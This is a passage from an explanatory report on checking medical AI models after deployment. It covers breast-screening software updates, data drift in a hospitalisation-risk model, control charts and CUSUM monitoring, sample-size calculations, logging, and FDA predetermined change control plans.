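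In a Swedish trial of version 1.7, two radiologists read examinations that scored 10 and one radiologist read the rest. Under that rule, the new version would give 58 women with cancer a second reader and take the second reader away from 11 others with cancer. This is a good exchange, but the hospital should look at those 11 mammograms before accepting the update. It may find that they have something in common and can then warn its radiologists about it. Small losses can also add up over several updates.

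The last row of the table is less encouraging, because the new version gave its top score to more of the healthy women whom radiologists had recalled. Seeing those scores might have made the radiologists more confident in their false alarms. They had read the mammograms without Transpara, so Larsen and colleagues could not measure the update's effect on recalls.

The two centres also used only one model of machine, made by Siemens, and the newest images were from 2018. A hospital with other machines would need to repeat the comparison on its own recent mammograms. It could do so without most of the follow-up by first finding the women about whom the two versions disagree, then having radiologists review those cases.

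### The readers' own examination

Few hospitals have 117,709 old examinations with known outcomes, but Britain's breast-screening programme already uses smaller sets to assess its readers. In the PERFORMS scheme, readers judge sets of 60 difficult mammograms whose correct answers are known from pathology or follow-up. All readers in the programme have to take part, according to AuntMinnie's *AI on par with breast radiologists for reading test cases*.

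Taib, James and colleagues used ten of these sets, totalling 600 cases, to compare two successive versions of the program Lunit Insight MMG and more than 1,200 human readers. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography*, a summary of their 2025 paper *Keeping AI on Track*, reports an AUROC of 0.93 for the old version and 0.94 for the new one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Specificity was 87.4 per cent for the old version, 88.2 per cent for the new one and 79.0 per cent for the human readers.

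These results make a serious deterioration unlikely. They do not show that the versions are equivalent, because 600 cases are too few to rule out a small deterioration or a problem in an unusual group of patients. The comparison with human readers may also favour the program, because readers know that a test set contains many cancers and may recall more women than they would at work.

The scheme's great advantage is speed, because the answers already exist. A national body could test a new version in days, before any hospital installed it, and publish one result for everyone. It could also check whether the program had marked the right spot. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared another set of AI results with those of 1,258 readers, first for each breast as a whole and then for each lesion.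 In the London researchers' tests on old mammograms, the program flagged 61 per cent of the women with cancer at two services but marked the lesion in only 55 per cent.

PERFORMS would not have detected the effect of the Aberdeen upgrade, because its images do not come from the hospital's own machine. It also cannot predict a recall rate, because its cases include a far higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening. A hospital could reasonably accept a national PERFORMS result as most of the acceptance test for a new version, then run that version silently on its own machines as commissioning. The organisers would need to keep the cases secret from vendors, as with any shared test set.

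### Who should set the threshold

In Aberdeen, the vendor chose the thresholds using health service data, and researchers tested them in a computer system the vendor could not access. For GEMINI, the vendor offered six preset operating points. In London, the study team, which included Google staff, reset the thresholds itself.

Although vendors know how their scores behave and can compare customers with the same machine, they should not choose the threshold. Choosing it also means deciding how many healthy women to recall in order to find one more cancer. Vendors have an interest in results that look good, and they do not run the clinics that would see the extra women. Even a small adjustment can determine whether the software marks a patient's cancer. In an earlier PERFORMS test reported by AuntMinnie, a program marked a cancer at a threshold of 2.91 but missed it at 3.06.

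The Aberdeen researchers considered letting each centre set its own threshold, but thought many would have too little data or expertise. They suggested a national framework with representative images. They themselves had so few cancers from after the upgrade that they gave the vendor 35 extra cases from one machine to make the new threshold more reliable.

In the most practical arrangement, the national screening programme would set the acceptable recall rate and the minimum sensitivity. The vendor or a national laboratory would calculate a threshold for each combination of machine, machine software and AI version. The hospital would then check that threshold on its own patients and decide when to start using it.

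In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, the Royal College of Radiologists tells departments to name a person responsible for monitoring AI and to involve medical physicists. In mammography, a physicist would often be the best choice because physicists already test X-ray machines after major changes. They would know when a machine was upgraded and could start the AI check on the same visit.

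Separate thresholds create a problem for radiologists, who may read images from several machines in one session. In the Swiss study, a score of 30 was above the best threshold for the Philips machine but below the one for the Siemens machine. A radiologist who saw only the number might wrongly dismiss a cancer. Instead of the raw score, the software could show whether the score was above the threshold for that machine. Kelly and colleagues suggest studying whether an extra calibration step could make thresholds more consistent between sites.

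### Whether a breast phantom can test an AI model

De Vries and colleagues suggest using realistic breast phantoms, which would solve the main problem with old mammograms. Staff could image the same phantom on the same machine before and after an upgrade, and any lasting change in the AI's score would then come from the machine.

Ordinary mammography phantoms are less suitable because a model trained on breast images may give them a meaningless score. *Inter-phantom variability in digital mammography* describes these phantoms as blocks of plastic or resin with embedded specks, discs and line patterns. They are used to measure image properties such as contrast and sharpness.

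*Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* (Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues, 2026) used a phantom that imitates the fat and glandular tissue of a compressed breast. It contained a spiky mass about 16 mm across, which radiologists said they would have recalled. The researchers X-rayed the phantom five times at each of many combinations of voltage, exposure and beam filter, and Transpara 2.1 scored the mass on a scale from 1 to 100.

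At the hospital's normal settings, the program found the mass every time, but the five scores ranged from 33 to 56 even though nobody had moved the phantom or changed a setting. Their standard deviation was 9 and their mean 42, a ratio of about 0.21. An X-ray machine's output fails its acceptance test if the same ratio exceeds 0.05. Very low exposures gave low scores because the images were noisy, but above a certain dose, more radiation did not reliably raise the score.

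The model was locked, but each of the five images had its own random noise. The result suggests that noise too faint to matter to a radiologist can change the score considerably. Scores for real patients may be steadier, because Transpara is designed to use four views covering both breasts, while the phantom imitates one breast in one view.

A physicist could still use such a phantom by averaging the scores from several exposures. If the scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 9, the average of five is uncertain by about 8 points either way, and the average of 25 by about 3.5. Taking 25 exposures of a phantom harms nobody and takes little time, and it would let the physicist detect a shift of 10 points on the day of the upgrade, before the machine was used on a patient.

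Interpreting the shift would be harder. One phantom represents one breast with one obvious mass, while most of the extra recalls in Aberdeen were of healthy women. A useful set would need several phantoms, including some with no lesion and some with faint ones. Researchers would also have to image them before and after a real upgrade and check whether the change in the AI's scores for them predicted the change in recalls. Until then, a hospital can use a phantom to detect that the AI is responding differently to a machine, but it will need patients' mammograms to choose the new threshold.

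## A hospitalisation-risk model at Clalit: detecting change in routine use

A breast-screening AI has one kind of input, the mammogram, and in Aberdeen the image files recorded when engineers had upgraded each machine. A model that works from medical records may have dozens of inputs from many departments. Any of those departments can change its methods without knowing that an AI model depends on them. In 2023, Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, discovered such a change a few months after it switched to a new blood-test kit. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes the case and proposes MedLog, a standard format for recording every use of a medical AI model.

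### A new test kit

Clalit's model estimates each patient's risk of hospital admission in the next year, and Clalit uses the scores to decide which chronically ill patients its nurses should contact first. The model combines many small decision trees and has 48 inputs, including age, diagnoses, medications and laboratory results. Clalit trained it in 2020 on data from 2018 and tested it on data from 2019.

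One input to the model is the patient's latest result for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells release into the blood. In March 2023 Clalit changed the LDH kit centrally. In mid-2023 its monitoring system flagged a shift in the LDH values, and an investigation traced the shift to the kit. Each patient's old result stayed in use until their next test, so the values continued to move away from the original pattern for 18 months.

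To measure the effect, Noori and colleagues ran the model on past data at three-month intervals, with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the uncorrected values would have changed the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10 per cent of patients, and by more than 1 percentage point for about 1 per cent.

The effect was small because the model gave LDH little weight. A decision tree also divides patients at fixed cut-offs, so many changes in a reading don't affect the score. If a tree splits LDH values at 250, a patient whose reading rises from 180 to 200 stays in the same group.

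The same shift in a more important input could have done serious harm, especially if Clalit acted on a fixed threshold. Suppose nurses called every patient with a risk above 20 per cent, and 3 per cent of patients scored between 19 and 20. A change that raised every score by one point would add 3,000 calls in a population of 100,000.

Monitoring is most valuable for changes that nobody reports. In this case, Clalit could have avoided the delay of several months if the people who changed the kit had told those who ran the model. The laboratory could then have tested the same blood samples with both kits and worked out how to convert the new readings, much as a physicist images the same phantom before and after an upgrade.

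### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

A hospital can monitor a model's inputs, its outputs or its performance against confirmed outcomes. In *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review, Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) express all three as comparisons with a reference period. For inputs, the hospital calculates a measure of the difference, δ, between the reference data and recent data, and investigates if

δ(reference, recent) > ε,

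where ε is a limit set in advance. For outputs, it makes the same comparison between old and new scores. For performance, it investigates if a measure such as sensitivity has fallen below the baseline by more than an agreed amount.

At Clalit, the LDH values were available as soon as the laboratory reported them. The scores were also available immediately, but they changed so little that output monitoring would probably have found nothing. Checking performance would have taken much longer, because the model predicts admissions over a year. For patients scored in March 2023, the outcomes were complete only in March 2024. Successful calls from nurses would also have prevented some predicted admissions and made the model look less accurate, as happens with sepsis alerts.

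Monitoring a model's inputs and outputs can miss a change in how the inputs relate to risk. If hospitals start treating a condition at home that used to require admission, patients with that condition will have the same records and scores as before, but a lower risk of admission. Detecting this error requires comparing the scores with outcomes.

Whether a change is detected also depends on the performance measure. Guan and colleagues cite a study of seven models that predicted acute kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients well, so monitoring the AUROC would not have revealed a problem, but their predicted probabilities no longer matched how often the injury occurred. This would matter to a service that treats everyone above a stated risk, though it might not matter to one that calls the highest-risk patients first.

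### A control chart and a cumulative sum chart

Results vary from week to week even when nothing is wrong. A control chart shows how much variation to expect. For a proportion such as a recall rate, ELFT's *P Chart Formulas* (2017), a sheet from an NHS trust, sets the limits at

p̄ ± 3√(p̄(1 − p̄)/n),

where p̄ is the average proportion and n is the number of people in that period. If a breast-screening service sees 400 women a week and its AI normally recalls 5 per cent of them, the limits are 0.05 ± 3√(0.05 × 0.95/400), or about 1.7 and 8.3 per cent. The service would investigate any week with fewer than 7 or more than 33 recalls. In a week with only 100 women, the upper limit would rise to 11.5 per cent.

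The chart judges each week separately, so a small but lasting rise can stay inside the limits for months. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the small excesses. The service first converts each week's count, x, into standard deviations from the normal count:

y = (x − μ)/σ

Here μ is 20 recalls and σ is √(400 × 0.05 × 0.95), or 4.36. The running total C is then

C = max(0, previous C + y − k).

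The allowance k, usually 0.5, removes ordinary variation, and the total never drops below zero. The service investigates when C exceeds a limit h, often 5. In this invented run, the true recall rate rises from 5 to about 6.5 per cent after week 4:

| Week | Recalls | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | −0.46 | 0 |
| 2 | 23 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 19 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 4 | 21 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 5 | 26 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
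| 6 | 29 | 2.06 | 2.44 |
| 7 | 24 | 0.92 | 2.86 |
| 8 | 28 | 1.84 | 4.19 |
| 9 | 25 | 1.15 | 4.84 |
| 10 | 27 | 1.61 | 5.95 |

No weekly value comes near the control chart's limit of 33, but the CUSUM passes 5 in week 10, six weeks after the change. A second running total, with the signs reversed, would detect a fall.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the two charts by the average number of checks before an alarm:

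| True change, in standard deviations | Control chart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

With weekly checks, the control chart would give a false alarm about once every seven years and the CUSUM about once every nine. The CUSUM detects small changes much faster, and the control chart detects large ones slightly faster, so manufacturers often use both, according to the chapter. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* recommends the CUSUM for radiology because drift there is often small and gradual.

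The chapter also describes an adjustment for the period after a repair, when the fault may still be present. Starting the total at 2.5 instead of zero cuts the average time to detect a change of one standard deviation from about 10 checks to 6, while the average gap between false alarms shrinks only from 465 checks to 430. A hospital could do the same after each update to an AI model.

All these figures assume that the hospital knows the normal average and variation accurately. In intensive care at the University Hospital of Bern, Noori and colleagues used a CUSUM to track the difference between a model's AUROC for men and for women. They had only about three months of data and used the first third to set the baseline. In early February 2026 the total reached 0.231, just over the warning level of 0.225, and then fell. They attributed the alarm to the small number of patients in each period.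 Fairness between groups is worth monitoring, but a hospital with few patients should expect such alarms.

### Many tests at once

Clalit's model has 48 inputs. Suppose a hospital tests that many inputs once a month, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each test. If nothing has changed and the inputs are independent, it will average 2.4 false alarms a month, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, or 91 per cent. Staff who investigate two or three false alarms every month may soon stop investigating.

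The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. Each test then has a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent, and the chance of any false alarm in a month returns to about 5 per cent. The correction also makes each test less sensitive. A real change that a single uncorrected test would detect 80 per cent of the time would trigger an alarm only about 28 per cent of the time.

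*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) points to newer methods that limit the share of alarms that are false. A hospital might accept, for example, that one investigation in ten will find nothing. It could also reserve its strictest monitoring for the few inputs that most affect the score. At Clalit, LDH would have ranked low by that measure.

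Testing too few cases at a time can also cause false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with no real change. A common measure, the population stability index, compares how many cases fall into each of ten bands. With its usual limit, it gave an alarm on all 30 days when each day had 50 cases, on 12 days with 150 cases, and on fewer than 2 days with 200. The exact numbers would differ in a hospital, but a small clinic that used the same limit could easily have the same problem.

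Testing fewer things can be unsafe, because an average can hide a serious error in a small group. At the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, Noori and colleagues examined 2.9 million predictions from an Epic model that estimates whether patients will miss appointments. For evening appointments, the model predicted that 32 per cent of patients would miss them, but 59 per cent did. Those appointments made up only 0.07 per cent of the records, so the error hardly affected the overall figures. Evening clinics also had a different mix of patients, with a far larger share of women's health appointments. A hospital should therefore choose the most important groups in advance and count them among its tests.

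### How many patients a test needs

A hospital can calculate beforehand how long it will take to detect a change. If the baseline rate is p₀ and the new rate is p₁, the approximate number of cases needed is

n = [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

The 1.645 gives a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a test for a change in one direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change if it is real. For a rise in recall rate from 5 to 10 per cent, the numerator is about 0.373 and the denominator 0.0025, so the service needs a sample of about 150 women.

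Only women with cancer count towards sensitivity. If 7.9 of every 1,000 women have cancer, a service that screens 1,000 women a month would need:

| Change | Cases needed | Women screened | Time to screen them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate rises from 5% to 10% | 150 women | 150 | Under a week |
| Recall rate rises from 5% to 6% | 3,100 women | 3,100 | 3 months |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% | 69 cancers | 8,700 | 9 months |
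| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 85% | 253 cancers | 32,000 | 2 years 8 months |

The service knows the AI's recalls on the day of the scan, so the London team could reset its thresholds after two weeks. To measure sensitivity, the service must also wait three years for the interval cancers, so a fall from 90 to 80 per cent could take nearly four years to confirm. By then the vendor may have replaced the model. The service could count only the cancers found at screening, whose diagnoses arrive much sooner, but that would leave out the cancers that both the AI and the human readers missed.

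These numbers are also optimistic, because the formula treats the baseline as exact. If the baseline comes from a sample of the same size, the service needs more than twice as many women in each period. The formula also describes a single test, and a service that repeated the test every month would have a false alarm about once every 20 months.

Services that use the same model could pool their results. Eight services of this size would screen 8,700 women in about five weeks. Pooling would detect a weakness in a new version of the model, but it could hide a fault at one service, such as the one in Aberdeen.

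### The case for formal tests

Dolin and colleagues think that hospitals should replace occasional manual reviews with formal statistical tests. They cite a review that found that only 9 per cent of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after installation. That figure does not measure what hospitals do.

Their scheme starts with a test for a change in the data. If the test finds one, the hospital tests whether performance has fallen by more than a margin, τ, that it has chosen as clinically important:

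baseline performance − current performance > τ

If performance has fallen that far, the hospital looks for the patients most affected, collects confirmed outcomes for them and recalibrates the model.

The main advantage is that the hospital has to choose τ and the acceptable rate of false alarms before it sees the results. Like setting a tolerance for an accelerator, this prevents people from explaining away a poor result. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that confirmed outcomes are scarce and late, and that tests on data with many variables may have little power.

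A small hospital could also take a pass as good news when it has too little data to detect a decline. With ten cancers, a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would detect a fall in sensitivity from 90 to 80 per cent only about one time in eight, so a pass would mean very little. The hospital should report how large a fall its test could have missed, and share data with other hospitals if that fall would be unacceptable.

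Because the scheme starts with a test of the data, it could also miss a change in what the inputs mean. The hospital should therefore check the model's performance on a schedule as well as after an alarm.

### Harmless shifts and hidden losses

Studies of chest X-rays show that data can change with little effect on a model's performance. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group before and after COVID-19 arrived. A detector that combined the images with the model's outputs found the change in patients during the first wave, though with a delay. But the model's average AUROC for 14 findings stayed about the same.

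The alarm was correct, since the patients had changed, but it did not mean the model had become worse at its task. Kore and colleagues see such alarms as a reason to re-evaluate the model, particularly where confirmed diagnoses are slow or expensive to obtain. They also found that results for individual findings were more likely to reveal a change than the average across all 14.

The detector's sensitivity depended on which group of patients increased. It detected a 5 per cent increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in those aged 65 or over only when it reached 30 per cent. With 4,000 images in each comparison, it detected a 40 per cent increase in male patients, but with 500 images it detected none of the increases tested. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

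In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate harmless changes from harmful ones. Their two chest X-ray models reduce an image to 1,024 numbers, then combine them into a score for each finding. The researchers changed the numbers in ways that cancel out in the second step, so every score stayed the same. A monitor tracking a condensed version of the 1,024 numbers raised an alarm in all six tests, while one tracking the scores raised none.

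They also tried the opposite with two other models, by shifting the scores directly. The four larger shifts made the predicted probabilities less accurate. The score monitor detected all four, and the monitor of the internal numbers detected none. When the researchers altered the images, for instance by blurring them, changes in the average predicted probability best indicated how much less accurate the probabilities had become, while changes in the internal numbers better indicated a loss of AUROC.

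These were artificial changes to public models of modest accuracy, so the results do not predict how often a hospital's monitor would be wrong. They support using input and output monitors together and treating their alerts differently from a confirmed loss of performance. A shift in the inputs should usually start an investigation, just as a reading above tolerance does for an accelerator. A large jump in the number of patients flagged may justify stopping use of the model without waiting for outcomes.

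### What the hospital has to record

All of these checks require the hospital to keep a record of what the model received and produced. A MedLog record has nine fields: a header (the time and other technical details), the model and its version, the user, the patient, the inputs, intermediate results, the output, the outcome, and any feedback from users. Staff can add the outcome months later.

In Bern, such records exposed a fault that doctors at the bedside could not see. The model there predicts circulatory failure, partly from blood lactate. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, its average predicted risk fell from 0.18 when the latest laboratory test was under two hours old to 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had learned to associate older tests with lower risk, because doctors order fewer tests for patients who worry them less. Noori and colleagues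 could find this only because the records included the age of each test as well as its result.

*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for imaging AI that six Canadian centres have installed. Each time a model runs, the platform records the inputs, outputs, time, model version and clinician's response. It also records when a model fails to run, and why. In about six weeks at the Montreal Heart Institute, 92 of 607 attempted analyses failed, all because the study contained no suitable images. Without the record of failures, staff could not have told a missing result from a normal one. The same danger arose in Aberdeen, when thousands of mammograms never reached the AI.

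A model's version number is not enough to identify the software in use. Kadoury and colleagues got inconsistent results from the same models because different versions of a supporting software library processed the images differently. They now package each model with its supporting software and ten benchmark examinations, and each centre must reproduce the expected results before using the model. Ten examinations are far too few to measure accuracy, but they serve as a quick acceptance test.

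Clinicians' feedback is easier to collect than outcomes but harder to interpret. In Montreal, clinicians rated about 15 per cent of the reports over 13 weeks, and 78 per cent of the ratings were positive. Kadoury and colleagues warn that this figure is not an estimate of accuracy, because clinicians look more often at cases that the AI has flagged or that they disagree with. The reasons for the negative ratings are more useful. The most common was a missed finding (41 of 140), and 19 concerned the wrong images or the wrong side of the body.

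Full records take up a lot of space and contain sensitive patient information. Noori and colleagues suggest storing links to images instead of copies, keeping full detail during trials and after major updates, and recording only a sample at other times. They warn that a sample chosen for high risk would miss faults that develop slowly in ordinary cases, so a hospital that keeps only a sample should choose at least part of it at random.

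## Predetermined change control plans: approving updates in advance

At Clalit, a blood test changed while the model stayed the same. When a vendor changes the model itself, the law may require a regulator to approve the new version first. In the United States, a vendor can get that approval in advance through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The FDA authorises the plan together with the device, and the vendor may then make the updates listed in the plan without seeking approval again.

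### Why an update may need a new submission

Many medical devices reach the American market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer must file another 510(k) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or a major change to its intended use. A broader rule for the highest-risk devices covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness. Manufacturers document smaller changes themselves, so they are the first to judge whether a change is significant.

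These rules work reasonably well for a device that changes every few years. But a vendor could retrain an AI model several times a year, and if each version needs a submission, the vendor may leave a known weakness in place for months. The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for AI in 2019, and a 2022 law authorised them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

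The vendor has to follow the plan exactly. If it makes a listed change but tests it differently, it will probably need a new submission. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seize the product. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission too.

### The three parts of a plan

The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). It keeps the three-part structure of the 2024 version. The details and examples below come from the 2024 version, which may differ from the current one on some points.

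The FDA has authorised plans for real products, such as PathAI's AISight Dx, which manages digital pathology images. Its guidance explains the method with hypothetical ones. One of these checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves the worrying images up the radiologist's list. The vendor wants to retrain the model to find more misplaced tubes, and to make it work with more types of X-ray machine. With invented figures, its plan might look like this:

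| Part | What it contains | Feeding-tube example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, the reason for it, how often it will happen and where | Retrain once a year to raise sensitivity from 88 to 92 per cent; add X-ray machines that meet a stated specification |
| Modification protocol | How the vendor will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, with pass marks | Test on 500 misplaced tubes that the developers have never seen; reject the version if sensitivity is under 92 per cent or specificity falls by more than 1 point |
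| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined | Retraining may help adults and harm children; images from a new machine may cause more false alarms |

The vendor has to set the pass marks before it sees any results, and the protocol must state that failed versions will not be released. The FDA lets the vendor repeat a test if the failure had nothing to do with the plan. That is sensible if a file was corrupted, but the vendor decides what caused the failure.

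If the vendor also used the same X-rays to teach the model to recognise a collapsed lung, the vendor would need a new submission, even if the model did this just as accurately, because the plan does not include that change. An aim such as "improve the model" would also be too vague. Australia's regulator rules out vaguely described improvements in its own draft guidance, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

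A predetermined change control plan is much like a specification with an acceptance test attached, except that the vendor and the regulator agree on it without the hospital. It does not replace commissioning, because the test data may not include a particular hospital's patients and scanners. The FDA wants the data to come from several sites, generally different from those that supplied the training data.

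### How common plans are, and what the public can see

The FDA had authorised around 107 devices with predetermined change control plans by about August 2025, according to Medtech Insight's *International Regulators Issue Final Cybersecurity Guidance*. By June 2026 it had authorised about 1,450 AI devices in all, according to a Congressional Research Service figure quoted by IntuitionLabs. These figures suggest that roughly 7 per cent of AI devices had plans, but the dates differ and the first count may include devices without AI. Eglovitch reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026) that Patryk Dabek and colleagues also found that most manufacturers were not using plans, and called this a "missed opportunity".

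One likely reason is that the vendor has to design tests for several future versions before it has sold the first one, and the rules differ between countries. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from IMDRF, a forum of medical device regulators, lists both difficulties. A hospital should ask a vendor without a plan whether it files a new submission for each update, judges its updates too small to need one, or doesn't update at all.

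The FDA recommends that a device's public summary describe the planned changes, the test methods, the pass requirements and how users will hear about updates. Vendors may leave out trade secrets. If a vendor chooses not to publish a 510(k) summary, it should give the safety information in the plan to anyone who asks. The FDA's authorisation letter names the plan and its version number, so a hospital can at least confirm that a plan exists.

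The results for each update are harder to obtain. The vendor produces the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA and keeps it in its own records. The FDA does not intend to review those updates later if the vendor followed the plan. So the agency examines the testing method beforehand, but possibly nobody outside the company examines the results before the new version reaches patients. This is the strongest reason for a hospital to run its own test.

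### What the hospital can expect

The FDA wants the labelling to state that the device has a change control plan and that updates may change its performance. After an update, the vendor should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. IMDRF suggests that a release note may be enough for a minor change, while a major one may need advance warning.

Hospitals have no general right to refuse an update. The FDA asks vendors whether users can read the new labelling before they install an update and whether they can opt out, but a vendor may answer no. The FDA also asks about plans to return to an earlier version, but only "if applicable". The guidance is addressed to manufacturers, so it contains no instruction for hospitals to retest.

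Medical device companies face a stricter rule when they use AI in their own factories. Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025), in *Navigating the EU AI Act*, describe software that inspects products such as heart valves and stents for defects. The company must validate it before use and again after any change. One common method gives the number of defective items needed as

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(reliability).

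To show with 95 per cent confidence that it catches at least 99 per cent of defects, the software must catch every one of about 299 test defects. A hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in the skull has no comparable duty under the FDA's guidance.

A hospital can get much of the same protection through its contract. The vendor could agree to give 30 days' notice of updates, show the version number with every result and keep the old version available for six months. The hospital also needs the right to postpone an update while it reruns its reference set. A permanent right to refuse updates would be less useful, because the vendor would have to support many old versions and some hospitals would keep faults that had been corrected elsewhere. Urgent safety and security fixes need a faster route, with the hospital testing them right after they are installed.

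Hospitals that run the software themselves have more control. On the platform Kadoury and colleagues describe, a model cannot appear on clinicians' screens without a label showing its version and last validation date. If its performance for a patient group falls outside the limits, the model goes back to silent running. If the problem persists, the hospital restores the earlier version.

### One update for everyone, or retraining at one hospital

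A plan must state whether an update will be the same at every site (a global change) or differ between sites (a local change). Global updates are easier to test because the vendor can pool cases from many hospitals, but average performance can improve even when performance falls at one of them. If sensitivity rises by 3 percentage points at nine hospitals of equal size and falls by 10 at the tenth, the average rises by 1.7 points.

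Local retraining could help the tenth hospital. The FDA's example is a program that recommends ventilator settings. The vendor retrains it for patients with a particular condition, tests it against their outcomes and installs the new version only at the sites concerned. The plan has to explain which local circumstances justify a different version, and the labelling should describe the version each site is using.

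The difficulty is finding enough cases. Suppose the tester runs the old and new versions on the same patients, all of whom have the disease, to show that sensitivity has not fallen by more than a margin m. The number of patients needed is roughly

n = 6.2 × d / m²,

where d is the share of patients on whom the two versions disagree. The 6.2 gives a version that is exactly m worse a 5 per cent chance of passing, and an equally good version an 80 per cent chance. If the versions disagree on 6 per cent of patients and the margin is 2 points, the test needs 930 patients. A hospital that sees 150 bleeds a year would need more than six years to collect them. A vendor with 20 such hospitals would need less than four months.

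Local versions also make it harder for hospitals to learn from each other, because a fault found in one version is weak evidence about the others. Hospitals should therefore try the global version first, then set a local threshold, and retrain the model only if it ranks their own patients badly.

### Models that keep learning

Some models could update themselves continuously using data from new patients. The FDA will consider plans for such changes and suggests that vendors set limits on how much the model may change. A plan does not have to allow self-updating, though the headline of Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) might suggest otherwise. People can instead make, test and install each update by hand.

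Staged testing depends on a fixed version of the model, and continuous learning removes it. A hospital could finish testing a model on Monday and be using a different one by Friday, with no event to prompt another test. The model could also learn from the effects of its own advice. A successful sepsis alert can look like a false alarm in the records, and a model retrained on enough of those records would stop flagging such patients.

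The vendor can avoid the first problem by letting a copy of the model learn in the background and releasing it as a numbered version every few months, once it has passed its tests. The released model would adapt more slowly to a new scanner or blood test. This delay matters little for most hospital uses, because the confirmed diagnoses the model learns from often take months to arrive anyway.

### How small losses add up

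A new version may be better in one way and slightly worse in another. It might work with more scanners, for instance, but miss a few more cancers. Vendors therefore often need a margin, which is the largest loss they will accept. If the margin is 2 points and each version is compared only with the one before, the losses can accumulate:

| Version | Sensitivity | Change from previous version | Change from original |
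|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | – | – |
| 1 | 88% | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 86% | −2 | −4 |
| 5 | 80% | −2 | −10 |
| 10 | 70% | −2 | −20 |

Even if every version is within the allowed margin of the one before it, the tenth could miss three times as many cancers as the original, a problem statisticians call "bio-creep". In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng and colleagues (2019) simulated several rules for approving updates. Bio-creep occurred regularly under simple rules that did not limit the overall rate of wrong approvals. Two rules that limited this rate controlled bio-creep and still approved most of the useful updates.

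Ten 2-point losses in a row would be extreme, and the new versions of breast-screening AI described earlier were about as accurate as the old ones or better. Smaller losses are more plausible and harder to stop. In the 930-patient test above, a version that was actually half a point worse would pass nearly 60 per cent of the time. Ten such losses in a row would add up to 5 points.

Repeated testing creates another risk, even with a strict margin. If a vendor proposes ten versions that should all fail, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one passes. The Bonferroni correction would reduce this chance to about 5 per cent, but each test would then need about 1,750 patients instead of 930.

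### Comparing each version with the original

The FDA's remedy is to test each new version against both the original device and the latest version. Under a 2-point margin, version 2 in the table would fail because it is 4 points below the original. The comparison with the latest version is still necessary because, if version 5 were 6 points better than the original, version 6 could lose 8 points and still be within the margin of the original.

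Comparing each new version with the original has drawbacks. The further a version moves from the original, the more the two tend to disagree, and the number of patients the test needs rises in proportion. If they disagree on 12 per cent of patients instead of 6, the test needs 1,860 patients. Successive small losses can also use up the margin. Once a version's sensitivity is 2 points below the original's, the vendor may have to reject any update that lowers sensitivity slightly further, even one that would greatly reduce false alarms.

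The original may also become too easy to beat. Suppose it detected 90 per cent of cancers when the FDA authorised it but detects only 80 per cent on images from newer machines. A new version that detects 81 per cent would beat it, yet miss nearly twice as many cancers as the original did when it was authorised. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), a follow-up to the work on bio-creep, deals with this kind of change and explains that the earlier safeguards work only if the data stay statistically the same throughout. A plan should therefore also set a minimum that no version may fall below, such as detecting 88 per cent of cancers in recent patients.

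American law helps prevent a similar decline from one product to the next. A company that claims its device is equivalent to a rival's must compare it with the version the FDA authorised, without any changes later made under the rival's plan. Otherwise, a product made worse by many small updates could become the standard for new ones. The updated version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

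Hospitals can apply the same rule with little extra work. When an update arrives, they should compare its results on the stored cases with both the baseline from commissioning and the results of the version it replaces. They need only the original software's saved results for this, not the software itself.

### Why a reference set wears out

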